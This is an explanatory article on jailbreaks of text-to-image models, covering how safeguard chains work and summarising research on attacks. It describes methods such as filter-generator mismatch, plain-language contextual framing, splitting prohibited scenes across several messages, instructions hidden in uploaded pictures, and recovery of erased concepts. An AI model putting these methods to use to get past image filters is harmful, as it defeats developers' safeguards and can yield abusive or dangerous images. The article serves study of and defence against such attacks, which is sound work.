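# Jailbreaks of image generators: harmful scenes and harmful written instructions

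## How image generators work and how they are kept within their rules

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes or edits pictures from a written request. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Google's Nano Banana series and the generators in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. People made more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models in September 2026, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and 4 billion a week by November 4, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At its lowest quality setting, Images 2.6 can finish a picture in as little as six seconds.

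Developers set rules on what their image generators may produce, and some users look for ways around them. An image can break the rules through what it shows, such as a sexual or violent scene, or through the text it contains, such as readable harmful instructions on a poster.

### One request from start to finish

If a teacher asks ChatGPT for a poster that shows pupils how to wash their hands in six numbered steps, the request passes through several models before the teacher sees anything. OpenAI describes this process in its system cards, the reports on risks and safeguards that it publishes with new models.

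The request first goes to the chat model, an ordinary language model that decides whether to call the image tool. It can refuse the request, and it may also expand or rewrite what the teacher typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons and searches the web before it draws. For the poster, it could look up the recommended steps, settle the wording and plan the layout. OpenAI also trained thinking mode to rewrite a request for prohibited content into a harmless version.

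The prompt filter next checks the request before an image is generated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a version in which language models compare the request with the company's policies and refuse it if it violates them. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and images that reach the image tool. If the teacher had uploaded a photograph of the school's washroom, the system would examine the photograph and the instruction together, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-looking instruction can produce a malicious edit when combined.

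The generator then makes the poster, and an image filter checks it. In OpenAI's system, the same safety reasoning model does this and blocks the picture if it finds a violation. Unlike the prompt filter, the image filter can check what the generator actually drew, including the many details nobody asked for. If the picture contains writing, the filter has to read it from the pixels.

The teacher's poster passes the checks, and the teacher sees it. OpenAI embeds an invisible watermark in the picture and attaches metadata that records its origin. Afterwards, the company also reviews conversations for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts. Every layer lets some prohibited images through and blocks some legitimate requests.

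### Two ways to make a picture

Most of the well-known generators of the early 2020s work by diffusion. The model starts from random noise, like television static, and refines it step by step into a picture. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a Markov chain, which means that each step depends only on the picture from the step before. At each step, a neural network estimates the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the next, slightly cleaner picture is a sample from that distribution. A text encoder, which is a language model, converts the request into numbers that steer every step. A setting called the guidance weight controls how strongly they steer. A higher weight gives pictures that match the request more closely but vary less.

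Autoregressive generators work more like a chatbot writing a sentence. The developer first represents pictures as sequences of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, each standing for a small piece of image. The model then predicts one token at a time, given the request *c* and all the tokens so far:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

A decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Words and image pieces can share one vocabulary, so a single network can handle both, as in research models such as Emu3. OpenAI moved from diffusion to an autoregressive model in March 2025, when it built image generation into its language model GPT-4o.

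The two methods can also work together. Some systems use a language model to interpret the request and a separate diffusion model to draw the image. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) includes a sample picture of a whiteboard with handwriting that shows tokens passing through a transformer (the network design behind most language models) and then a diffusion stage. Because the handwriting is part of a demonstration picture, it is only a hint about how the product works.

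Neither procedure includes a step that tests whether the finished picture is allowed. OpenAI's system does its checks with separate models, which run around the generator on the company's own computers. So a person who downloads a generator such as Stable Diffusion and runs it at home runs it without those checks. The developer can bundle a filter with the files, but the user controls the code and can delete the filter.

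A downloaded model still keeps the effects of its training. A developer can remove explicit pictures from the training data, as OpenAI tries to do, and a model trained on few such pictures tends to draw them badly. But anyone with full access to the model can remove this protection by training it further on material of their choice. An attack on a downloaded model therefore tests the generator and any safeguards its owner chose to run with it, while an attack on a commercial service has to get through the service's whole chain of safeguards.

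### What the rules prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, cover all of the company's products. Users may not use them for:

- sexual violence or intimate content without the consent of the person concerned
- child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI made any part of it
- the promotion or facilitation of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating
- terrorism or violence, including violence motivated by hate
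- developing, obtaining or using weapons
- illicit activities, goods or services
- a real person's likeness, without consent, in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic

The full list also bans fraud, impersonation and election interference. The ban on weapons development applies whether an answer is typed in a chat or appears on a poster. OpenAI also prohibits "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", so an outside researcher who tries to get a generator to break its rules without the company's permission violates its terms.

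OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which accompanied the March 2025 generator, set out rules for images that were more specific than a general policy. Violence in an artistic or fictional setting was generally acceptable, but OpenAI aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts". The generator could draw hateful symbols for critical or educational purposes, provided the picture did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. On written instructions, OpenAI aimed to stop the generator from making pictures that tell people how to commit theft, violence or other crimes, or that give guidance on weapons.

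Many of these rules depend on context and purpose, which a filter must infer from a short request and a picture. OpenAI acknowledged that the boundaries were hard to draw. It chose to be more permissive in borderline cases of violence and bullying than with its earlier DALL·E generators, partly to learn from how people used the new one.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a request built to make a model produce what its developer's rules prohibit. Asking openly for a prohibited picture usually fails, because a filter recognises the request. The attacker therefore needs a request that looks acceptable and still leads to the prohibited result. Liu, Cui and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. If M(x) is the model's output for a request x, the attacker wants to

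maximise S_harm(M(x)), subject to S_tox(x) < ε

where S_harm scores how harmful the output is, S_tox scores how harmful the request looks, and ε is the threshold at which the filter blocks it. The gap between the two scores is the attacker's opportunity. The formula leaves out the image filter, though, and a commercial service adds that second constraint: the output has to be harmful and also get past a model that is looking for harmful outputs.

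Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the attack obtained an image that the study's judge (a person or another model) counted as harmful. Suppose a study tests 50 harmful goals. The prompt filter refuses every attempt at 20 of them, and the image filter withholds the pictures generated for another 8. The attacker receives images for the remaining 22, and the judge counts 18 of those images as harmful. The attack success rate is 18 ÷ 50, or 36%. The denominator has to include the blocked goals. Dividing by 22 instead would give 82%, which measures how often the delivered images were harmful and leaves out most of what the safeguards did.

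### How generators learned to write

A jailbreak can produce readable instructions only if the generator can write legibly, which generators could barely do until recently. In 2022 the developers of Stable Diffusion listed "cannot render legible text" among its known limitations. A street scene from one of these models might look convincing except for the unreadable shop signs.

Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, traced much of image generators' difficulty with rendering text to the text encoder. Popular encoders split text into word pieces and replace each piece with an identification number. A common word often becomes a single number, which does not show its spelling, so the generator had to draw letters that its input did not specify.

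The Google group first tested encoders on spelling, without images. The largest version of T5, a standard encoder that works on word pieces, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. ByT5, which reads text byte by byte and so has access to the letters, reached 98%. T5 did somewhat better on moderately common words, because those are more often split into several pieces, which give clues to the spelling.

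The researchers then trained image generators with different encoders, asked each for signs bearing a single word, and checked the results with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. With encoders that had access to individual letters, accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. When asked for irregular past tenses such as "fought", the other models added a regular ending in 11% of samples, drawing words like "fighted". This suggests that they were working from the word's meaning and a rule of grammar instead of its spelling. All the models still sometimes dropped or merged letters, and all struggled with longer passages, which the researchers attributed to the part of the system that draws the image.

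Very large language models learned to spell without direct access to the letters in words. PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, spelled more than 99% of English test words correctly after 20 examples, but in 2022 a model that large was impractical to use in an image generator.

By March 2025 OpenAI had put the generator inside a large language model, and accurate text was one of its main selling points. This fits the 2022 finding, although OpenAI published no experiment with the launch that isolates the cause. The generator was not yet dependable. OpenAI labelled its showcase pictures with the number of attempts behind them, and a street scene full of legible parking signs was the best of about eight. In its summary of the addendum, OpenAI nonetheless described the model as "reliably incorporating text into images". In the full addendum, it warned of the accompanying risk that, without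 safety controls, the model could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons."

OpenAI released its next version, gpt-image-1.5, in December 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. In a demonstration that month, OpenAI requested a newspaper page containing a whole article, with every number exact. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026 with dense text, web search and a thinking mode that let it reason before drawing, which Google's Nano Banana Pro could already do. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* that the new version could produce up to eight matching pictures from one request and was better at small print, icons and non-Latin scripts. Software developers paid OpenAI between $0.006 and $0.211 for a standard square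 image, depending on quality.

Images 2.5, released in September 2026, made infographics more accurate and improved layout. By then, image generators could write text well enough for answers in their images to be graded. To measure the model's knowledge of biology and computer security, OpenAI gave it tests designed for language models and had it draw its working and final answer as an image. Graders then marked the final answer in the image.

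## The difference between showing harm and writing instructions

An image generator that can write an exam answer into a picture can also write prohibited instructions into one. The rest of the picture may be harmless, so a reviewer who checks only for violent or sexual scenes would miss the instructions. In 2026, two research groups named and defined this kind of jailbreak, and both definitions cover much more than instructions.

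### Two definitions from 2026

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreaks of image generators into depictive and inscriptive ones. A depictive jailbreak produces an image of a harmful scene, such as a violent or explicit one. An inscriptive jailbreak produces an image of an otherwise innocent scene that contains harmful writing.

They also give a formal condition. Let F be the generator and p the attacker's request, so that F(p) is the finished image. Let T be a way of getting the words out of an image, whether OCR software or a person reading. T(F(p)) is then a string of characters. If r is the harmful thing the attacker wants, the attack succeeds when

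T(F(p)) ~ r

which means that the extracted text conveys a harmful message matching r. The request and the image also have to pass whatever filters the system has.

In practice, the test is to transcribe every word in the picture and read the transcript on its own. If it is still harmful, the jailbreak was inscriptive. A realistic image of a beating has no words to transcribe, while a poster of numbered steps for a burglary loses almost nothing when typed out. Ying and colleagues conclude that an image like the poster "carries precisely the harm of the text it contains".

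Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TY=>0*, use the term "instruction-dense visual jailbreak" for an attack that makes a generator produce "detailed, readable, and actionable harmful instructions within images". The category they test is about as wide as Ying and colleagues' inscriptive jailbreak, although this wording is narrower and would exclude a hateful slogan, which contains no instructions. Xie and colleagues define their attack's requests to allow either actionable instructions or "other harmful textual content", and their sample pictures include toxic statements as well as procedures.

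The two groups also disagree about how harmful these images are. Ying and colleagues consider an image as harmful as the text it contains. Xie and colleagues argue that the image may be more harmful, because people can easily read it and share it widely.

A depictive output is an image whose harm lies in the scene, person or object it shows, and a text-carrying output is one whose harm lies in its words. An instruction-carrying output is a text-carrying output whose words tell a reader how to do something harmful. The formal condition above covers text-carrying outputs whether or not they contain instructions.

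### Copied text and composed text

If someone types a racist slogan into a request for a poster, the generator only has to copy it. If someone else gives only a topic, the generator has to compose the sentences itself. Both posters can satisfy the formal condition, but only the second may give the person information they lacked.

Ying and colleagues state in prose that the generator must produce the harmful text itself rather than copy it from the request, but their formula omits this requirement. The formula would need a further condition, for instance that T(F(p)) contain harmful information absent from p.

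Xie and colleagues treat two dangers together. Text that a model would refuse to write in a chat can reappear inside an image, and the generator may then elaborate on it. They designed their main attack to produce elaboration, but their pilot experiment tested copying. They sent each of 400 harmful requests to a Google image model in two versions, one asking for a text reply and the other for an image displaying the words of the request itself. The model complied more often with the image version, by an average of 43.8 percentage points.

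That comparison is weak because an image that displays a question does not answer it. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock, but draws a sign reading "How do I pick a lock?", has disclosed nothing about how to pick one. The pilot may well show that the model is more permissive about harmful words in pictures, but it cannot show that the model would have written the answers.

The distinction also affects which safeguard might catch the harmful text. A prompt filter can check words that the generator copies from the request. If the generator composes the words itself, the prompt filter runs before they exist and can only predict them, so only the image filter can check the result.

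The boundary between copying and composing text is less clear in a commercial service, because the chat model may write the wording before the image tool copies it. Judging what the user gained therefore means comparing the user's own request with the finished picture, regardless of which part of the service wrote the text. Some cases also fall in between, such as translating a text or filling the gaps in an outline. A generator that corrects one mistake in a dictated recipe has composed only a few words, but those words could be what makes the recipe work.

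Text copied from the prompt cannot teach the requester anything new, but it can still do damage. Other readers may learn something from it, and a professional layout may make a false notice more convincing.

### How each kind of output does harm

Ying and colleagues list a phishing email, a chemical synthesis manual and a fraudulent notice as documents that an image could contain. The words in all three are harmful, but they hurt people in different ways.

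A slur or slogan can humiliate the people it targets or encourage others to despise them as soon as someone reads it. It doesn't need to contain any facts to have this effect. The generator adds little beyond lettering and design, since most people who want to spread a slogan already know it.

A forged document, such as a false evacuation order or bank letter, harms the reader by deceiving them. Its contents are meant to be false, but it has to look real, so the letterhead, typeface and stamp matter as much as the wording. A forgery is therefore partly a depiction, because a transcript of its text alone might not deceive anyone.

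Instructions are different because their reader is usually the person who will do the harm, and the victim may never see the image. Self-harm instructions are an exception, since the reader is also the victim. The intended harm happens only if the instructions are correct and someone understands and acts on them.

Incorrect instructions can still cause accidental injury. In a report to Congress on published bomb-making information, the US Department of Justice (1997) quoted a member of an internet discussion group who complained that he had nearly lost his arms after following a posted recipe for an explosive.

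A rough formula for the number of harmful acts that a set of instructions leads to is

harmful acts = N × u × c × a

where N is the number of people who see the instructions, u is the share who understand them, c is the chance that they are correct, and a is the share of those who understand them who then act on them successfully if they are correct. To take invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people see a correct set of instructions, half of them understand it, and one in 5,000 of those acts on it. The result is one harmful act. A clearer layout that everyone understood would double that to two. If the instructions were wrong, the result would be zero with either layout.

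Xie and colleagues' argument about reading and sharing concerns N and u, and leaves c and a unchanged. The formula also makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because it treats all readers as interchangeable. Someone determined to commit a crime will probably struggle through an ugly page that a casual reader would abandon, so good layout may make the least difference to the readers most likely to cause harm.

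People sometimes act on published instructions, although the evidence is often indirect. Investigators who reviewed their files for the Department of Justice found that people who attempted or planned terrorist attacks often owned manuals on explosives and other weapons. In some cases, the investigators could only infer from possession that the offender had used the manual. In others the evidence was more direct, as when a bombing suspect in Kansas admitted working from a *Reader's Digest* article. The article was a true-crime story, not a set of instructions, but it described a murderer's devices in detail.

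Depictions can cause harm in fewer steps than written instructions. A sexual image of a real person made without consent violates that person even if no viewer does anything further, and a gory picture can distress whoever comes across it. Neither has to be accurate to cause harm, and the falseness of a fake nude is part of the injury.

But depictions can also be used to commit later crimes. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders use AI to make abuse images of real children, including children they know, and use AI images to groom and blackmail children. A growing volume of such material could also affect the identification of real victims. So the contrast between immediate and delayed harm holds for typical cases of each kind, but less well for others.

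### Where the line gives trouble

The definitions combine two separate questions. The first is whether the harm lies in the scene or in the words. The second is whether it happens when someone sees the image or when someone follows it as instructions. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Harms when someone sees or believes it | Harms when someone follows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm in the scene** | A sexual or violent picture | A wordless step-by-step guide |
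| **Harm in the words** | A slur or a forged notice | Written instructions |

The top right cell is hard to classify. Furniture companies sell bookcases with assembly guides that contain almost no words, and people can follow them. A guide to something dangerous could work in the same way. Its transcript would be empty, so it could not be an inscriptive jailbreak, and each panel might show only hands, tools and containers, which nobody would call a harmful scene. Ying and colleagues' procedure for judging success starts by extracting the text, so it would count such a guide as a failed attack. In the terms used above, the guide is a depictive output, even though it does harm by instructing the viewer.

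Labelled diagrams don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. The text extracted from a wiring diagram is a list of part names, which doesn't explain how to connect the parts, and the drawing without its labels may be useless as well. The information is in the arrangement, which a person reading the picture would take in but T discards because it keeps only a sequence of characters. The formal condition is too strict for images like this, and a sensible test would have to consider what a reader learns from the words and lines together.

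Whether a technical drawing works as instructions depends largely on the reader. A dimensioned drawing specifies what an object looks like but not the steps for making it. A trained machinist could work out those steps from the drawing, but most people could not. OpenAI's 2025 warning about its GPT-4o generator covered "schematics" as well as instructions, which is sensible given the risk. Including schematics in an experiment makes scoring harder, though, because one judge might consider a drawing actionable while another would dismiss it as decoration.

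A harmless picture and a harmless caption can also be hateful together, as when a caption naming a group of people appears on a photograph of an animal. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, collected 1,400 requests for such combinations, covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. They had a language model draft the requests and removed any in which the picture or the words were unsafe alone. Each remaining request includes the words to put in the picture, and the generator copies them.

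Ying and colleagues group this work with earlier depictive attacks, but the images fit poorly there because they are designed so that the picture alone passes inspection. They are not inscriptive either, because the transcript also passes. They belong to a further category in which only the combination of picture and text is harmful, and hardly any of them would be instructions.

This is a practical problem for filters as well as a classification problem. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) turned the 2024 requests into a test for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They added the captions after generating the pictures because the generator made too many spelling and layout errors. Many pictures appear twice, once with a caption that makes the combination harmful and once with a harmless caption.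 The test has 659 harmful images and 971 benign ones.

The researchers examined six open models' written explanations of 96 of the images. The models described the picture and the caption adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but without special prompting to reason step by step, they successfully explained why the combination was harmful in only 52.1% to 76.0%. In a separate test of 457 pairs that differed only in the caption, the best rate of getting both images right was 35%.

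OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 on a measure that averages performance on harmful and benign images, where guessing gives 50. The best open model scored 67.3 with the same plain prompt. Saha and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's lead to the benign pairs, which only it reliably classified as benign. Most of the open models improved when asked to describe the picture and the words separately before considering them together, which suggests that they could interpret each part but had failed to connect the two.

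Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. One image in the harmful set shows dollar bills emerging from a machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". Saha and colleagues count it as harmful because it refers to counterfeiting. An open model classified it as a harmless joke, and plenty of people would agree with that classification. When harm depends on an implied meaning, a judge has to decide what the image implies before deciding whether it breaks a rule, and reasonable judges will differ on what it implies. Written instructions for making a weapon are easier to interpret because their meaning is explicit, but it is hard to find out whether they would work.

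### How the law treats images and instructions

Criminal law dealt with both kinds of material long before image generators existed. Its rules for images mostly concern what the image shows. In the UK it is a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual abuse images of children, including AI-generated ones. The law covers AI-generated images partly through the term "pseudo-photograph", which means an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. For intimate images of adults, the central issue is consent. Non-consensual images cause harm for as long as they stay online, so a short deadline for removing them makes sense. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that platforms must now remove them within 48 hours of a valid report.

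Rules on instructions need some other test, because a chemistry textbook and a bomb manual can contain the same facts. American law looks at the state of mind of the person who shares them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), traces the relevant provision, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), to the aftermath of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, when someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online within hours. The provision makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, in either of two situations:

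- the person intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence
- the person knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime

The maximum prison sentence is 20 years. Without that intent or knowledge, the same words are generally lawful. The Department of Justice had advised Congress that the First Amendment's protection of free speech usually prevents the government from punishing people for spreading truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if it is dangerous. The provision covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a poster about stealing money with counterfeit cheques, the subject of one of Ying and colleagues' sample requests.

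Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information, or to view it online, if it is "of a kind likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing" a terrorist act. The House of Lords held in *Regina v G* (2009) that the prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

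In *K v R* (2008), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether section 58 also covered propaganda. The defendant faced charges over an al-Qaeda training manual and two other texts, one of which argued that Muslims had a duty to work for an Islamic state. The prosecution maintained that a document urging people to commit terrorism was "useful" to terrorists. The court disagreed and limited the section to documents likely to give practical assistance, which is close to the line between slogans and instructions. Distributing slogans can still be a crime under a separate provision of the Terrorism Act 2006, which covers publications that encourage terrorism.

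The prosecution had also argued that a London street atlas would count if its owner meant to give it to a terrorist. The Court of Appeal rejected this too. It held that the information itself has to arouse suspicion, and that prosecutors cannot use outside evidence of intent to turn an innocuous document into a prohibited one. Intent matters much more under the American provision, where distributing an ordinary blasting manual could be enough for a conviction if the person distributing it intends a violent crime.

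Neither provision mentions whether the instructions are correct, although a recipe that could not work would be hard to call "likely to be useful". Neither requires that anyone carry them out. Legislators chose to intervene before reading leads to harm, and used intent, knowledge or practical usefulness to exclude most innocent readers and publishers.

Child protection law goes further and treats some instructions almost as strictly as images. Since 2015 it has been an offence in the UK to possess an item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". The original wording left out pseudo-photographs, so it might not have covered a guide to making AI abuse images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, found that offenders were widely sharing one such guide, written for a mainstream image generator. The *Crime and Policing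 Act 2026* extends the offence to these guides. A separate section makes it an offence to make, possess or supply tools made or adapted for generating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That section did not take effect when the Act became law.

Wordless and partly visual instructions have been easier for the courts to handle than they are to classify under the 2026 definitions. Section 58 expressly covers photographic and electronic records. In a later Court of Appeal judgment, published by the National Archives, the defendant had two terrorist handbooks and two instructional videos on making explosive devices. The judges treated all four as plainly likely to be of practical assistance, without distinguishing between text and film. According to the case summary in *Zafar and others v Regina*, the defendant G, whose case went to the House of Lords, had collected and drawn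 diagrams in prison, along with other information and plans to bomb an army centre. He said he had done it to upset the prison.

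## Experiments that made models depict prohibited scenes

Researchers who attack image generators have mostly tried to obtain pictures of nudity or violence. Xie and colleagues, whose attack elicits text, describe the earlier work as aimed at unsafe objects and scenes. Published success rates vary from zero to 100%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of target. An old generator running on the researcher's computer behind a single filter is far easier to attack than a current commercial service.

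The attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker who has downloaded a model has its weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate which changes to a request would make a prohibited picture more likely. According to *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), these attacks do not generalise to commercial services, which keep their weights private. An attacker using such a service sees only a picture or a refusal, but can use each result to adjust the next request. An attacker who wants to avoid attention can prepare a request elsewhere and submit it only once, learning nothing about the service beforehand.

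### Early attacks on Stable Diffusion and DALL·E

OpenAI's DALL·E 2, released in 2022, relied on a list of forbidden words, according to *Exposing the Guardrails*, a 2025 study of the safeguards in OpenAI's generators. A word list fails because people can describe the same scene in other words. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI put a language model in front of the generator to revise requests and filter out harmful content. This still left gaps, because the language model and the generator's text encoder sometimes interpreted the same sentence differently, and the safeguards covered some languages poorly.

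SneakyPrompt, an attack from 2023, automated the search for wordings that would not be blocked by repeatedly sending a blocked request with small changes. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company White Circle, reran SneakyPrompt and two later attacks. The three attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on versions of Stable Diffusion by their own measures, but human reviewers confirmed no successes on DALL·E 3.

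Some new papers still report very high success rates against old models. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) reports rates of 90% to 99%, as scored by automatic detectors, against Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind a text filter. That generator dates from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about the services most people use now.

### Concepts that stay in the weights

Anyone who downloads a generator can delete its filters, so some researchers try to train concepts such as nudity out of the model itself. They call this concept erasure, but the erased concept can often be recovered.

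A model's response to a word is partly separate from its ability to draw what the word names. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that make the model less likely to produce it. Methods built around a keyword often only steer the model. One of the paper's tests uses descriptions that never name the video-game character Mario but can still make a model draw him.

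Researchers have responded by including known attacks in the erasure training. *VisualErase* (2026) points out that this protection still depends on text, and that other researchers have since recovered erased concepts without text. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes an "illusion of robustness", illustrated with a version of Stable Diffusion that was supposed to have forgotten golf balls. Its main test gives the model a partly generated picture containing traces of the concept and measures whether the model completes it. A model that resists every text attack can still fail this test. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that earlier tests of the same general kind found traces of the concept after many erasure methods.

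In the comparison by *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), the erasure method that best resisted attacks switched off the neurons associated with the concept. The paper's own method came a close second and did less damage to unrelated concepts. But further training can undo even good erasure, so erasure mainly stops people unwilling to do that training. The results also carry over poorly to commercial services, because attack requests optimised on one diffusion model often fail on another.

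### When the filter and the generator read a request differently

A prompt filter checks the user's words for unsafe intent, while the generator's text encoder turns the same words into guidance for a picture. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy and define it formally. Let A_F(x, c) measure how recognisable a visual concept c is to the filter in request x, and let A_G(x, c) measure the same for the generator. The attacker wants an altered request x′ for which

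A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

In words, the concept becomes much harder for the filter to recognise while staying about as clear to the generator.

Li and colleagues trace the mismatch to two differences. The filter and the generator may split text into units differently, so a word can be lost in one and partly preserved in the other. They may also handle grammar differently. A filter built on a language model responds to the meaning of the whole sentence, whereas the generator's encoder responds mainly to which things the sentence mentions.

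An attack published in August 2026 prepares its requests without contacting the target. The researchers used public filters as stand-ins and kept altered requests that the stand-ins classified as safe and that still matched the original concept. They tested 150 harmful requests on six systems, each combining one of two prompt filters with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Each request produced up to four pictures, and the attack counted as successful if an automatic detector flagged at least one as unsafe. The average success rate was 29.2% with one detector and 33.3% with another, about 8 and 12 percentage points above the strongest rival attack.

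The attack's requests got past a simple text classifier 75.3% of the time, but past a filter built on a language model only 49.3% of the time. Success also depended on the generator. The simple classifier let through the same share of requests whichever generator it was paired with, but by one detector's count, the attack succeeded for 50% of requests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 35.3% with version 3.5 and 18.7% with the XL version. None of the six systems had an image filter, so the averages probably overstate what an attacker could get from a service that has one.

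Li and colleagues also tried the attack on GPT-Image-2, a 2026 OpenAI generator with undisclosed safeguards, using a smaller sample of apparently 45 requests. The service returned images for 93.3% of them. With four pictures per request, the success rate was 26.7% according to one detector and 40% according to the other. A rival attack got an image for every request, but the first detector flagged none as unsafe when it checked one picture per request. Changing a request to hide a concept from the filter often hides it from the generator too, which then produces a harmless picture.

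### Plain requests with an implied meaning

Ordinary users rarely have stand-in filters or search programs. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested what people can do with plain language alone. They wrote five families of requests, each placing the prohibited content in a context that normally suggests a legitimate purpose.

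These requests exploit filters' reliance on explicit signs of harm. A prompt filter is unlikely to block text that contains no forbidden term and resembles thousands of legitimate requests. The image filter can then fail for a similar reason. It may recognise a knife and a frightened face, each ordinary on its own, but miss the threat they imply together.

The study's headline success rate of 74.47% comes from an old version of Stable Diffusion. It is the best result for the most successful attack family, measured by one of three automatic detectors with four pictures per request. With one picture per request, the same detector gave 54.95%. The other four families scored between 35.6% and 63.4% across the three detectors with four pictures per request. The paper's printed averages for its own attacks are lower than these individual rates imply, by about ten points in one case, so the individual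 rates are a safer guide. The strongest automated attack in the comparison averaged 86.6%, so plain language did surprisingly well for a method that needs no equipment.

Mustafa and colleagues made 150 attempts with each family of jailbreaks on four current services: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%, and the most successful family worked at least 69% of the time on every service. The similar results suggest that the four companies' services share a weakness.

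The seriousness of the weakness depends on what Mustafa and colleagues counted as a success. They relied on existing safety checkers and their own inspection of the pictures. Some of their sample requests are for artistic nudity or for a vaguely threatening scene in which nobody is hurt. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed violence in artistic and fictional settings, so some of these pictures may have been within a developer's rules. The study is good evidence that plain language can produce suggestive and borderline pictures on demand, but weaker evidence that it can produce explicit ones.

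### Meaning built up over several messages

People often refine a picture through conversation, asking for a scene and then for changes. The service has to remember the earlier messages, and that memory creates another opening. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, describe the process as

I = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))

where Q is the series of messages and I is the final image. The prompt filter F_in checks the messages, the memory Mem combines them, the generator M draws the result, and the image filter F_out checks it. The weakness lies in the order. The prompt filter examines each message before the memory combines them, so a series of acceptable messages can add up to a prohibited request that no text filter has examined as a whole.

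Commercial programming interfaces generally treat each request separately, which makes attacks that span several messages hard to study on a real service. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a simulated service that could keep the whole conversation, summarise it or retrieve the most relevant parts, and they tested it with a range of filters. Their attack spreads a prohibited scene over several messages and further divides any message that the filter blocks. Against OpenAI's filters, the best of six earlier attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, and the new one did 20 percentage points better. It also worked on two real services, DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen.

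An obvious remedy is to check the combined request. OpenAI's safety reasoning model for Images 2.5 checks everything that reaches the image tool, so it could catch what a filter that checks each message separately would miss. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, measures this weakness with separate tasks for editing over several turns and for combining several pictures.

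A user can also supply part of the request as a picture. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) tested image-editing models with 1,054 pictures that contained harmful instructions, covering 15 categories of risk. On part of this test, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 rejected most harmful requests when they were typed but were "highly vulnerable" when the request was in the picture. Two other models, Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream 4.5, were vulnerable either way. The commercial developers had apparently put most of their effort into blocking typed requests, although editing models also take instructions from pictures.

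### Harms outside a classifier's categories

An image filter may miss a harmful picture because it was never trained to detect that kind of harm. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the results of several widely used detectors with human labels. NudeNet, a free program that detects nudity, found none of 40 graphically violent pictures and about one of 103 pictures of self-injury. The safety checker associated with Stable Diffusion found about four of the violent pictures and none of the self-injury pictures.

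NudeNet worked as designed, but a developer who relied on it alone would have no protection against violent images. A broader detector, Q16, found all 40 violent pictures, but only about a quarter of the pictures it flagged were violent. A service that used it as a filter would therefore block many harmless pictures.

NudeNet also did badly on nudity, finding only 8% of the confirmed nude pictures from DALL·E 3 and 24% of those from GPT-Image-2. This is partly because the pictures had already got past the services' own filters and were unusually hard to catch. On pictures from Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, NudeNet found 55%.

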